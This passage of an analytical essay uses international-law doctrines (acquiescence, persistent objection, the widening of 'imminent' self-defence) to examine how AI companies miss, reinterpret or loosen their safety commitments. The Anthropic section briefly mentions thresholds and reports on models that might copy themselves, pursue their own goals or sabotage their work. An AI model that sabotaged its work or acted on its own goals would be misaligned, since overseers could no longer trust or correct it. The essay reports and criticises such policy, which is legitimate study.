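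Treaty law establishes in advance when silence counts as consent. When a state joins a treaty, it may attach a reservation, a statement that it will not accept some provision as written. Under the Vienna Convention, another party generally counts as accepting the reservation if it raises no objection within twelve months of being notified. The Seoul commitments on AI don't require a company to notify anyone directly when it changes its approach, and they don't define what silence means.

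### The persistent objector

Objection prevents acquiescence, and it can also make a state a persistent objector, exempt from a new customary rule for as long as the objection lasts. Under conclusion 15 of the 2018 conclusions, the state must express its objection clearly while the rule is forming, make it known to other states and maintain it persistently. A spoken or written statement is enough, even without action to back it, but an internal memorandum is not. The state need not respond to every instance of the practice, especially once its position is well known, but it must object again when silence would suggest that it had abandoned its objection.

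A state that objects only after a customary rule has formed is bound by it, and the United Nations commentary states that "there is no such thing as a subsequent objector rule". A state that abandons its objection also becomes bound. The 2018 conclusions do not address peremptory norms, which are rules that no state may depart from, such as the prohibition of genocide. In separate conclusions in 2022, the International Law Commission said that persistent objection has no effect against these norms.

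The Norwegian case is one of the two cases usually cited for the rule. Britain argued that a line across the mouth of a bay could be at most ten miles long. The judges found that this was not a general rule, because too many states used other limits. They added that the limit would not apply to Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed attempts to apply it to the Norwegian coast. Norway also benefited from Britain's silence in the same judgment.

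The other authority is the Asylum case, decided a year earlier. Victor Raúl Haya de la Torre, a Peruvian politician accused of military rebellion, had taken refuge in the Colombian embassy in Lima. Colombia claimed that a Latin American custom allowed the state granting asylum to decide whether the offence was political, and that this decision bound the other state. The International Court of Justice (1950) found the practice too inconsistent to support such a custom. The judges said that even if the custom existed among some states, it could not bind Peru, which had repudiated it by not ratifying the 1933 and 1939 conventions that contained the rule.

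The Asylum ruling is hard to reconcile with conclusion 15. States fail to ratify treaties for many reasons, including lack of parliamentary time, and only eleven had ratified the 1933 convention. Peru's failure to ratify looks more like silence than a clear objection, but the judges read it as a refusal.

In both cases, the judges had already found that the alleged rule did not exist, so they didn't need an exemption to reach their result. This is one reason some scholars doubt that the persistent objector rule is real. Jonathan Charney argued in the 1980s that states' conduct gave it little support, and that objectors rarely hold out once a new rule is established. For example, the United States, Britain and Japan resisted a twelve-mile limit for coastal waters for years, but all three eventually adopted it. Patrick Dumberry made a similar case in 2010 and also questioned the rule's logic.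 If customary rules bind states because they consent, it is odd that new states are bound by rules made before they existed, but if consent is not the basis, it is hard to see why an early objector should be exempt.

James Green, who wrote a book on the subject, thinks that states invoke the rule often enough to show that it exists, but that its conditions are demanding and few objectors meet them. The UN commentary takes roughly the same position, acknowledging "differing views" but describing the rule as widely accepted. The sceptics may well be right that a lone objector seldom wins a permanent exemption, but an objection can still give the objector more time, and it leaves a record that the objector never agreed.

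### The missed Seoul deadline

At least eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published nothing that METR recognised as a safety framework by the end of 2025, almost eleven months after the February deadline. METR's list did not include Mistral or Samsung, whose home countries, France and South Korea, had each hosted an AI summit.

The first two conditions for acquiescence are easy to meet here, because the promise had a deadline, anyone could check a company's website, and many months passed. The British and South Korean governments had reason to react, since they had announced the pledge and were the obvious parties to uphold it. But they do not appear to have publicly criticised any company for being late. They may have preferred to complain in private, or worried that a public rebuke would discourage companies from signing anything else. The signatories that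 had met the deadline also had reason to react, since they had accepted constraints that their competitors had not.

Most of the public objections came from outsiders. The Midas Project kept a public record of which signatories had delivered what they promised, and paid particular attention to xAI. The draft framework that xAI published in February 2025 covered only future models not yet in development, and the company said it would revise the draft within three months. When no new version had appeared by May, the Midas Project pointed this out. In July xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model, without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI by name. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called the company's handling of safety irresponsible. In August xAI published both its framework and a report on Grok 4.

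It's impossible to say how much the criticism contributed, since xAI had promised a framework anyway and had other reasons to produce one, such as European law. But the companies that drew less attention had produced less by the end of the year, which is at least consistent with the idea that someone has to complain.

Governments' silence has not changed what the Seoul text means. "Before the next summit" sets a fixed deadline, and later practice cannot move it from February to December. In treaty-law terms, the governments tolerated late performance, much as the parties to the Geneva Convention of 1864 tolerated the red crescent during one war. Their silence is more likely to weaken the next deadline, because a company that saw eight others miss the last one without any government publicly criticizing them will probably not treat the next one as urgent.

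### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro was about the meaning of a word. Google released the model on March 25, 2025, presenting it as its most intelligent yet, but published no model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Within days, anyone with a free account could use the model. In early April, Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, said Google considered the release "experimental" and would publish the card when the model became generally available. She said the company had already done safety testing.

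The risks to the public depend on who can use a model and what it can do, and calling it experimental changes neither. Google's White House commitments call for reports on significant new "public releases" and make no exception for experimental ones. Delaying a report has some justification, because developers learn from early users, a preview may change before its final release, and a report on a version that lasts three weeks would soon be out of date. But if a company can offer a model to everyone and still call it an experiment, it can choose when its duty to report begins.

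Google claimed an exception to its duty to give the public a report, without denying the duty itself. By the reasoning in the Nicaragua case, claiming an exception confirms the duty but leaves its scope open, so the response of others mattered. The conditions for acquiescence would have been met quickly here, because Google had launched the model with great publicity, the report's absence was widely known, and people using the model had an obvious interest in its test results.

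Journalists and policy researchers objected within weeks. Google published a six-page model card 22 days after the release, on April 16, well before general availability in June. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, called the documentation meagre. A longer technical report followed in June.

The objection with the most political weight came in late August, when 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, of breaking the Seoul commitments. They asked it to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, to set a timetable for publishing safety reports, and to name the government bodies and outside testers involved in each release. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including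 the Seoul ones, and that its models underwent rigorous checks, some of them by the British government's AI Security Institute. Evidence of testing does not explain why the safety report came after the release, which is what the parliamentarians wanted to know.

The AI Security Institute was better placed than any parliamentarian to know what Google had shared and when. But it cannot compel companies to give it access to their models, so it could lose access it needs if it quarrelled publicly with one of them. Its silence fits one of Azaria's alternative explanations and is weak evidence of whether it approved.

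Google's practice did change. In November 2025 it launched Gemini 3 Pro as a "preview" and published a model card and a report under its safety framework at launch. By then, a company that relied on the word "experimental" could expect the press to report it. But Google does not appear to have adopted the parliamentarians' definition of deployment, so it remains free to return to the old reading. Objectors had made the "experimental" exception harder to use, but another was available. When Google upgraded a reasoning mode in February 2026, the argument was about whether the result counted as a new model.

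OpenAI also found an exception in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a "frontier" model (one at the leading edge of capability). The two companies' different excuses made missing reports seem more ordinary, and this required no coordination. An early objection is therefore more useful than a late one, as in customary law. At that point, critics could still describe a release without a report as a departure from what the companies had promised.

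### Meta and the European code

Meta used objection to stay outside a norm that was still forming. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that shows developers of general-purpose AI models how to comply with the EU's AI Act. Eight days later Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would not sign. He said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". In February, while experts were still drafting the code, he had said that Meta would not sign the text as it stood.

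By the standard of conclusion 15, this was a model objection. Kaplan stated it clearly and publicly, gave reasons, and did so before the code had become settled practice. Even someone who thinks his reasons were poor can tell exactly what Meta has and has not agreed to.

Meta's refusal to sign the code had limited legal effect, because the AI Act binds the company either way. Legislation works for companies roughly as peremptory norms do for states, by setting a minimum that applies even to those who object. Meta gained the freedom to choose its own means of compliance, but the Commission said that companies outside the code would have to show their compliance in other ways and could expect more requests for information.

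Other companies objected less completely. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest of the code, particularly its rules on copyright. Google signed the whole code while warning that European rules might slow the development of AI. Google is still bound by the code, because expressing doubts when signing does not exempt a company. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed, which left Meta as a conspicuous holdout. If most of these companies had refused, no norm would have been emerging for Meta to resist. The UN commentary likewise distinguishes a single state that escapes a rule by objecting from a large group of states whose opposition prevents the rule from forming.

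Openly refusing to sign a commitment may harm it less than signing it and then following it laxly. If Meta had signed the code and read it loosely, other signatories could have cited its conduct as evidence of what the words meant in the industry. Because Meta did not sign, it has no part in interpreting them. Its refusal also does not release it from the Seoul commitments it signed in 2024 or the safety framework it published in February 2025.

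## How legal opinions widened the meaning of "imminent"

Meta avoided a rule by publicly refusing to accept it. Governments that want more freedom to use force usually claim self-defence instead, and have their lawyers explain how far that right extends. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and states disagree about whether a state may strike first when it sees an attack coming. States that think this is allowed, including the United States and Britain, have long accepted that the attack must be imminent.

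In ordinary English, an imminent event is about to happen. Since 2002, American and British government lawyers have interpreted the word to depend on several factors, of which time is only one. They did this in opinions, speeches and articles, while the UN Charter stayed the same.

### A steamboat on the Niagara River

In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada held an island in the Niagara River, and an American steamboat, the *Caroline*, carried supplies to them. On the night of December 29, a force from the Canadian side crossed into the United States, drove off the crew and set the boat on fire. At least one American died.

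Britain's own legal advisers were the first to assess the raid. In an opinion dated February 21, 1838, they found that the British forces had acted "with a view of self-preservation" and were fully justified. Forcese quotes the opinion in *Neutrality and Its Limits*.

New York had charged a Canadian with murder over the raid, and Britain demanded his release. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied on April 24, 1841, with the test that lawyers remember. Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The force also had to be neither unreasonable nor excessive. Among other things, Britain would have to show that the raiders could not have waited for daylight. In 1842 Lord Ashburton, a British envoy, accepted the test, argued that the raid had met it, and expressed regret that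 Britain had not apologised sooner.

Webster's formula does not contain the word "imminent". Later lawyers divided it into necessity, proportionality and imminence, using "imminence" as a label for "no moment for deliberation". Scholars still disagree about whether the raid met this standard. According to *The Merits of the Case*, one historian concluded that it hardly did, while many other scholars think it did, although the Canadians could have waited for the boat to enter their own waters. The formula was demanding and, unusually, the government that had suffered the attack wrote it and the government that had carried it out agreed to it. The judges at Nuremberg relied on the formula in 1946 when they rejected the claim that Germany had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing.

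The United States still took a strict view of imminence in 1981, when Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* quotes the American position that there was no evidence Iraq "had launched or was planning to launch an attack". The United States also held that the capacity to destroy another state did not by itself justify force.

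### Adapting the concept

President George W. Bush's White House published its National Security Strategy in September 2002, a year after Al Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington. The strategy acknowledged that lawyers had usually required an imminent threat, most often a visible mobilisation of armies, navies and air forces, to justify pre-emptive force. It said the United States "must adapt the concept of imminent threat" to its new adversaries, and should act even if the time and place of an attack remained uncertain.

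Because the White House openly proposed a change, others could openly reject it. In 2004 a panel of senior statesmen and officials, reporting to the UN Secretary-General, accepted force against an imminent attack but said that a state facing a more distant danger should take its evidence to the Security Council. Britain did not accept the American doctrine either. In March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, Attorney General Lord Goldsmith confidentially advised the prime minister that international law recognised no right to pre-empt dangers beyond an imminent attack.

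Lord Goldsmith repeated this to the House of Lords in April 2004, but added that the meaning of imminence "will develop to meet new circumstances and new threats". He said a state could act on evidence of further imminent attacks by terrorists, even if it had no specific evidence of where they would happen or what form they would take. This relaxed what a government must know about the place and manner of an attack but not its timing, since the evidence still had to be of imminent attacks.

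### The white paper

In September 2011 an American drone strike in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and a leading figure in Al Qaeda. The Department of Justice's *Lawfulness of a Lethal Operation Directed Against a U.S. Citizen* (2011), usually called the white paper, set out when it would be lawful to kill an American citizen who was a senior operational leader of Al Qaeda or an allied group. An informed, high-level official had to determine that the target posed "an imminent threat of violent attack against the United States", capture had to be infeasible, and the operation had to comply with the laws of war.

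The department's lawyers wrote that an imminent threat did not require clear evidence of a specific attack "in the immediate future". Officials should instead consider the "relevant window of opportunity" for a strike, the possibility of reducing harm to civilians, and the likelihood of preventing later disasters. If an Al Qaeda member had recently taken part in activities that posed an imminent threat, and no evidence suggested that he had given them up, this also supported the conclusion that he posed an imminent threat now.

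Webster wanted Britain to show why it could not wait before using force. The presumption reverses that burden, because an American official could now count a lack of information about the target as a reason to strike.

The Department of Justice quoted a 2004 speech by Lord Goldsmith for support. He had said that a state could act in self-defense without knowing where or how an attack would come, but the department cited him in a passage arguing that a state need not know when. It did not quote his rejection of force against more remote threats.

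The Express Tribune, citing NBC News, reported that two Senate committees had received the white paper on condition that they not discuss it publicly. NBC published an unsigned copy in February 2013, and the Justice Department soon released a version that appeared identical apart from its heading, according to Crook (2013), in *U.S. Department of Justice 'White Paper' addresses legal basis*. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, complained that the legal memos behind it were still secret. In 2014, a court ordered the release of the main memo, with parts blacked out.

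Foreign governments such as Pakistan's protested American drone strikes but said little about the white paper's definition of "imminent". Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, made the most direct official criticism. He wrote in 2013 that past involvement in planning attacks could not make someone a lawful target without evidence of a specific and immediate attack.

### From an article to government policy

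Daniel Bethlehem had been the chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office until 2011. In 2012 he published sixteen principles on self-defence against armed groups in the *American Journal of International Law*. The eighth principle replaced the question of whether an attack was about to happen with an assessment of all relevant circumstances, including:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat;
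- the probability of an attack;
- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity;
- the scale of the attack and the harm it would probably cause;
- whether the state would have other chances to defend itself effectively with less harm to others.

Immediacy had been the whole test, but it was now half of the first factor. Bethlehem repeated Lord Goldsmith's point that a state need not know where an attack would come or its precise nature, but he required a "reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that one was imminent. This standard is more careful than the white paper's, under which a threat is presumed to continue until evidence shows otherwise.

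Bethlehem had discussed the principles with government and military lawyers from several countries, but no government had adopted them, and he offered them for debate. The journal printed several replies, including the article *Dangerous Departures* by the American scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell.

Governments then took up the list. Brian Egan, the State Department's Legal Adviser, presented Bethlehem's factors as part of the American approach in an April 2016 speech, published by Lawfare as *State Department Legal Adviser Brian Egan's Speech at ASIL*. Jeremy Wright, the British Attorney General, endorsed them in London in January 2017, but insisted that Britain still rejected force against threats that had not yet materialised. Britain had already used the wider reading in August 2015, when a Royal Air Force drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria. The government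 has never published its legal advice on that strike. Australia's Attorney General, George Brandis, endorsed the factors a few months after Wright.

Most other governments never responded to these speeches or took a public position on the five factors, although Mexico organised an informal meeting of Security Council members in 2021 to discuss its worries about expanding claims of self-defence. The silence of most states is weak evidence of acceptance under the conditions for acquiescence, because a lecture in London does not obviously require other governments to respond.

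### When the word became optional

On January 3, 2020, an American drone killed Qasem Soleimani, the commander of Iran's Quds Force, at Baghdad airport. American officials first said he had been planning imminent attacks. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo then acknowledged that the government did not know precisely when or where the attacks would have happened. President Donald Trump said Soleimani had been targeting four embassies, but Defence Secretary Mark Esper said he had seen no specific evidence of this. Trump later wrote that it did not really matter whether the threat was imminent, because of Soleimani's "horrible past".

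The American letter to the Security Council relied mainly on earlier attacks by Iran and the militias it supported. In less than a week, the justification for the strike had shifted from future attacks to past ones. Iraq protested that the strike violated its sovereignty, and Agnès Callamard, who had succeeded Heyns at the UN, concluded that it was unlawful.

The question of imminence arose again in June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme. *United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Galbraith, 2025) reports that Israel cited "the threat of imminent Iranian attacks" and called this the "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. Israel also claimed that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran. The United States joined the bombing on June 22 and said it was defending Israel, so the legality of its strikes depended on the legality of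 Israel's. At an emergency Security Council meeting, Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone expressed doubt or disbelief that the American strikes were lawful, and only Israel clearly supported them. The United States had voted to condemn a similar attack in 1981.

The US Coast Guard had traditionally stopped alleged drug boats and arrested their crews. From September 2, 2025, the military destroyed them and killed nearly everyone aboard. *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* (2026), a report in the *American Journal of International Law*, describes the official argument that drug trafficking by the cartels was itself an armed attack on the United States, so the United States was acting in self-defence and was in a "non-international armed conflict", a war against organised armed groups. Under this argument, the government did not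 have to show that an attack was imminent, because one was already under way.

According to the journal's report, this argument fails because an armed attack requires at least physical coercion by military means, and selling drugs does not meet that requirement, however many people the drugs kill. Other governments objected to the strikes much more loudly than they had objected to the speeches about imminence. Colombia, Mexico, Venezuela and France condemned the strikes or called them unlawful, China criticised them in the Security Council, and several countries stopped sharing related intelligence with the United States.

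American officials used both arguments about Iran in 2026. The United States and Israel attacked on February 28. Days later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been an "imminent threat", because Israel was about to attack Iran and Iran would have retaliated against American forces. Trump contradicted him within hours. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* points out that the United States had helped to plan the Israeli attack, and that a state can't claim self-defence against the response to an attack it is taking part in.

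The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) called the war "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict" with Iran. It mentioned imminence only to say that any analysis of it must take account of decades of Iranian conduct. The State Department's Legal Adviser, Reed Rubinstein, made the fullest legal case on April 21 in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". He argued that the conflict had never ended, so the United States did not need to show that another attack was coming.

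Rubinstein found support in Egan's speech. Egan had said that once a state had lawfully used force against an armed group, it need not reassess whether an attack was imminent before every later action, as long as hostilities continued. Rubinstein applied this to a war against another state, and also argued that a state in an ongoing conflict need not keep reassessing whether its force was necessary and proportionate. *On the State Department Memorandum* objects that Egan had not said this about necessity and proportionality, and that the American government's 2016 legal framework kept both requirements during a conflict. Rubinstein's claim that none of the parties had declared an end to hostilities after the June 2025 fighting was also disputable, because Trump had announced its "Official END" at the time.

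The Jerusalem Post reported that more than 100 experts in international law called the war a clear violation of the Charter and found no evidence of an imminent Iranian threat. But the ongoing-conflict theory has independent defenders. One argument, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law about Israel's attack on Iran's nuclear programme, is that the imminence test applies only before a war begins, and that Iran and Israel had been at war since at least April 2024. This is plausible if the first use of force was lawful and the war really continued. Otherwise a government could avoid the test by pointing to any earlier exchange of fire.

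### How an opinion changes a rule

The process begins with an adviser who works for the party that wants to act. In the United States this is often the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice binds the rest of the executive branch, according to a Just Security article on war powers. Its lawyers hear from the officials who want to carry out an operation, but nobody represents the people it may kill or the country where it will take place. An executive order of February 2025 made the legal views of the president and the Attorney General controlling for all federal employees, which left lawyers even less room to dissent. An AI company is in a similar position when it interprets its own safety framework.

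The legal adviser then keeps the word "imminent". The United States announced in its 2002 National Security Strategy that the concept of an imminent threat had to change, and it met resistance. The white paper kept an "imminent threat" as its first condition, so an official could truthfully say that the government killed only people who posed one. A listener who did not know the paper's definition would have taken this to mean that an attack was close.

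Next, the adviser replaces a test based on timing with one based on several factors. Bethlehem assigned no weights to his factors, and the large scale of a possible attack can make up for weak evidence that it is close in time. Two honest officials could apply the factors to the same facts and disagree, and it would be difficult to prove either wrong.

The finished opinion protects the people who rely on it. The white paper argued that a killing under its conditions would not be murder, because officials would be acting with public authority, and that courts were not an appropriate place to review the decision beforehand. According to The Intercept (2025), the secret opinion on the boat strikes likewise claims that the personnel involved are immune from prosecution. *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield* explains why such an opinion appeals to military officers,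 who must obey orders but refuse patently illegal ones. An opinion from the Justice Department removes that dilemma. It also gives everyone who relied on it a reason to defend its reading of the law.

Later advisers cite an earlier opinion and go a little further. The white paper did this with Lord Goldsmith's speech. Bethlehem wrote about armed groups, but Rubinstein cited him in a discussion of a nuclear threat from a state. The same thing has happened outside the law on imminence. The Office of Legal Counsel wrote a memo on the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* reports that the office treated the boat strikes as part of an existing armed conflict and claimed that civilians who assist "war-sustaining activities" are lawful targets. *Was the Iran Strike Constitutional?* describes the same pattern in executive-branch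 opinions on the president's power to use force without Congress. Each opinion goes further than the last, and together they no longer meaningfully constrain a president who wants to use air power.

The legal reasoning usually draws little protest when it becomes public, partly because it is released late. The government published comparable opinions on Libya and Syria fairly soon after writing them, according to Just Security's *Professional Responsibility and the Boat Strikes*. It has kept its opinion on the boat strikes secret. On September 30, 2026, a federal judge found that the Pentagon had treated that opinion as "its effective law and policy" (quoted in the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo Secret*, 2026) and ordered the government to let him read it. The government was still resisting publication in late November, by which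 time the strikes had killed some 234 people (Kalmbacher, *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses for withholding OLC memo*, 2026).

The boat strikes are a partial exception to this last step, since many governments condemned them at once. But they objected to the killings and the short official justifications, and couldn't answer the legal opinion because they had never read it. Their protests make it harder to claim that international law has changed, but the opinion's authority inside the American government doesn't depend on foreign consent.

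### The hidden attacker

The best argument for the wider test is that Webster's formula depended on the threat being visible. An invading army has to gather near a border, and the defender can wait until its purpose is clear. The September 11 hijackers boarded ordinary flights, and by the time their purpose was clear, the defender had almost no time left. Someone planning such an attack may appear once, on a remote road, and then hide in a city until the attack is over. A government that must wait until just before the attack may never get another chance to stop him, or may get one only when he is surrounded by civilians.

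On this view, timing always served as evidence of necessity. Webster wanted proof that Britain had no alternative, and a state usually lacks alternatives because it lacks time. If the last chance to prevent an attack comes weeks before it, a state that acts then has no alternative either. With nuclear weapons, that chance may come even earlier, and Rubinstein argued that it might come before an enemy has built a bomb. The *Caroline* case gives this argument some support, because the boat was supplying rebels and was not about to attack anyone.

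Critics answer that a test without a time limit no longer restrains anyone. An official can always say that this might be the last opportunity, since nobody knows when a hidden enemy will reappear. Under the white paper, a leader who is "continually planning" attacks poses an imminent threat every day until he publicly gives up, so "imminent" describes the kind of person he is, and officials can't use it to judge when force is allowed. The same reasoning would let a state's enemies attack it first. In 2002, many governments could have said that American preparations for war with Iraq left Iraq only a short window of opportunity.

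The defence argues convincingly that a government should not have to know exactly when and where an attack will happen, such as which train a bomber will board. But it does not justify treating a lack of evidence that someone has stopped planning attacks as evidence that he has not, or explain why the government that wants to strike should alone judge whether a threat is imminent. A last-opportunity test could still restrain governments if officials had to identify the attack they feared and show why they could not expect a later chance to prevent it. Bethlehem's requirement of an objective basis is a step towards such a test, although his article could not give anyone the power to enforce it.

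### The interrogation memo

The Office of Legal Counsel has reversed a reinterpretation of this kind at least once. American law makes torture abroad a crime and defines torture as intentionally inflicting "severe" physical or mental pain. On August 1, 2002, when the CIA wanted to use harsh methods on captured Al Qaeda suspects, the office advised the White House that physical pain was severe only if it matched the pain of a serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". John Yoo drafted most of the memo and Jay Bybee signed it. They took the standard from health benefits laws that used similar words to describe a medical emergency. The law still said "severe", but under the memo's reading it excluded much of what most people would call torture.

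Jack Goldsmith, an American law professor unrelated to the British Attorney General, took over the office in October 2003. He concluded that the memo was badly reasoned and far broader than necessary. In late April 2004, photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq became public, and in June the *Washington Post* published the memo. Goldsmith withdrew the memo that month and resigned at the same time, expecting that his resignation would make it hard for the White House to reinstate it. In December his successor, Daniel Levin, published a replacement that dropped the comparison with organ failure.

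Several things made the withdrawal possible. Goldsmith had the authority to withdraw the opinion and, because he hadn't written it, no need to defend it. The leak let outside lawyers read the reasoning, and few respected ones would support it. The photographs made it hard for the administration to stay silent. The opinion was also a single signed document that could be withdrawn, whereas the wider meaning of "imminent" is now spread across the speeches and letters of several governments.

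The reversal changed less than it seemed to. Levin wrote in a footnote that the office's earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees would have been the same under his standard. In May 2005 the office secretly reapproved waterboarding and other harsh methods in new opinions that used his more careful definition. President Barack Obama ordered officials in January 2009 to stop relying on any of these opinions. Three months later his Attorney General, Eric Holder, announced that the Justice Department would not prosecute interrogators who had followed the opinions in good faith.

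## How AI companies reinterpret their own thresholds and definitions

The American lawyers who widened the meaning of "imminent" worked for the government that wanted to strike, but in a separate office from the officials who made that decision. AI companies have less separation between interpreting the rules and making decisions under them. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about what the policy means and also approves decisions to develop and deploy models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), this officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. At OpenAI, a panel of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, and whether the model has crossed a threshold. The panel also advises the company's leadership on safeguards,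 but leadership can reject its advice.

Questions about what a threshold or definition means tend to come up just before a release, when the company has a finished model, test results and a launch date. A strict interpretation at that point can delay the launch.

### The price of crossing a threshold

Anthropic has described this incentive itself. Karnofsky warned from experience that rigid promises bias the tests. He wrote that the company's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher).

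The pressure matters because test results are rarely clear. They may show neither that a model is dangerous nor that it is safe, and the decision then depends on whether the company requires proof of danger or proof of safety.

Anthropic interpreted its threshold cautiously when it activated its stricter weapons safeguards in May 2025. But it had been building them since at least October 2024, when it published a description of them. Much of the work was already done, which made caution easier than it would have been if the safeguards didn't exist yet.

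### Three days late

In October 2024, a year after its first policy, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and published four shortfalls:

- It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy without amending the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
- Some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
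- The tests in one domain were not designed to show the sixfold safety margin that the policy called for between current models and a dangerous capability.

Anthropic thought all four posed minimal risk, which is surely right for the three-day delay. Few companies publish such a list. However, in three of the four cases, Anthropic then changed the rule to match its practice. The new policy, issued the same day, extended the interval from three months to six, although a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) would trigger an assessment sooner. It let staff choose new tests without the board's prior approval. It also replaced the sixfold margin with "informal estimates" of how a model's abilities would grow. In the remaining case, the missing techniques, Anthropic mainly promised to change its practice by keeping track of the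 gaps.

Anthropic doubled the time a model could go on improving between assessments, from three months to six, just after finding the old limit hard to meet. It made the change publicly and explained that the shorter interval had produced rushed tests. A good test twice a year may well be better than a poor one every quarter, but missing a deadline by three days justifies a week's grace, not another three months. Outsiders also had no way to check whether the tests had improved enough to make up for being less frequent.

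Another change in the same revision looks more like honest correction. Under the first policy, a model able to copy itself and survive on its own would have triggered stronger safeguards. Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts more tests and faster preparation. It said the original threshold was a stopgap while it worked out what the danger was, and it no longer thought such a model needed the stronger safeguards. It also added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research. Its reasoning can be disputed, but it concerns how dangerous the capability is, whereas the reasoning about the interval concerned how hard the rule was to follow.

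### The promise to write the next rules early

Anthropic's first policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. This meant it would have written the level-four tests before it had a model that might fail them, and before anyone had a commercial reason to want easy tests.

Anthropic dropped this promise on March 31, 2025, less than two months before it first activated its level-three safeguards. In the changelog at the back of the policy, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment, reasoning that dangerous capabilities don't come in neat levels. On its public updates page, where more people would look, Anthropic described the revision as "minor updates" and didn't mention that it had dropped the commitment. It mentioned only the replacement, a promise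 to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

The replacement is also weaker, since a company can reconsider its thresholds without changing them. In Anthropic's defence, the same revision added two more advanced thresholds, one for help to state weapons programmes and one for a dramatic acceleration of AI research, with some detail on the safeguards they would require. This served part of the old promise's purpose. But version 3.0 later stopped listing controls for future levels, calling the practice "overly rigid".

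Six weeks after dropping the promise, Anthropic rewrote the footnote on insiders in its level-three security standard. The old footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a capable foreign intelligence service. The new one excluded every sophisticated insider and every insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic could still have carried out all of its October 2024 security plans, which it called non-binding and which included a programme against insider threats and a rule that several people must approve access to the weights. But it could now say that it met its standard even if those measures were not good enough to stop a skilled employee.

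### From one junior researcher to the whole staff

The threshold for AI research has changed most. Anthropic cares about this capability because a model that can do AI research could help produce more dangerous models faster than anyone can test them. In its 2025 policy, the lower of two thresholds was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". If a model crossed it, the company had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had dealt with them.

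On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold. It also admitted that ruling the threshold out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". So it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for any model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5.

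The report covered the kind of risk that the affirmative case was meant to address, which reduced the damage that a wrong finding could do. Anthropic deserves credit for that and for stating its uncertainty. But the finding is weak evidence, because the company could rule out the threshold only by subjective judgment and has admitted to pressure to do so.

Two weeks later Anthropic issued version 3.0, a rewrite that removed the threshold and also dropped the company's pause commitment. The only remaining threshold for AI research was the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had previously used this to measure the higher of its two thresholds.

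Suppose Anthropic has a model that can do everything a junior researcher does but has not doubled the pace of progress. The old policy required Anthropic to present an affirmative case to the public. Under version 3.0, the model does not meet the threshold for AI research. It may meet a new threshold for models with wide access to sensitive systems and some capacity to act alone. Anthropic promises to describe such models' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk in its regular risk reports. The policy now recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" that such models will not commit catastrophic sabotage, which Anthropic expects to do but doesn't guarantee.

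In exchange, the public gets risk reports every three to six months that cover all of Anthropic's public models, whether or not the company admits that any of them has crossed a threshold. Anthropic now has less incentive to deny a crossing, mainly because less depends on one. The new system is probably a better source of information, but it is a weaker constraint, and Anthropic adopted it two weeks after saying that it could barely rule out crossing the old threshold. If a threshold is hard to measure, that is a good reason to replace it with one that is easier to measure. Anthropic did not do that, though it wrote in the new policy that adding thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure might be sensible.

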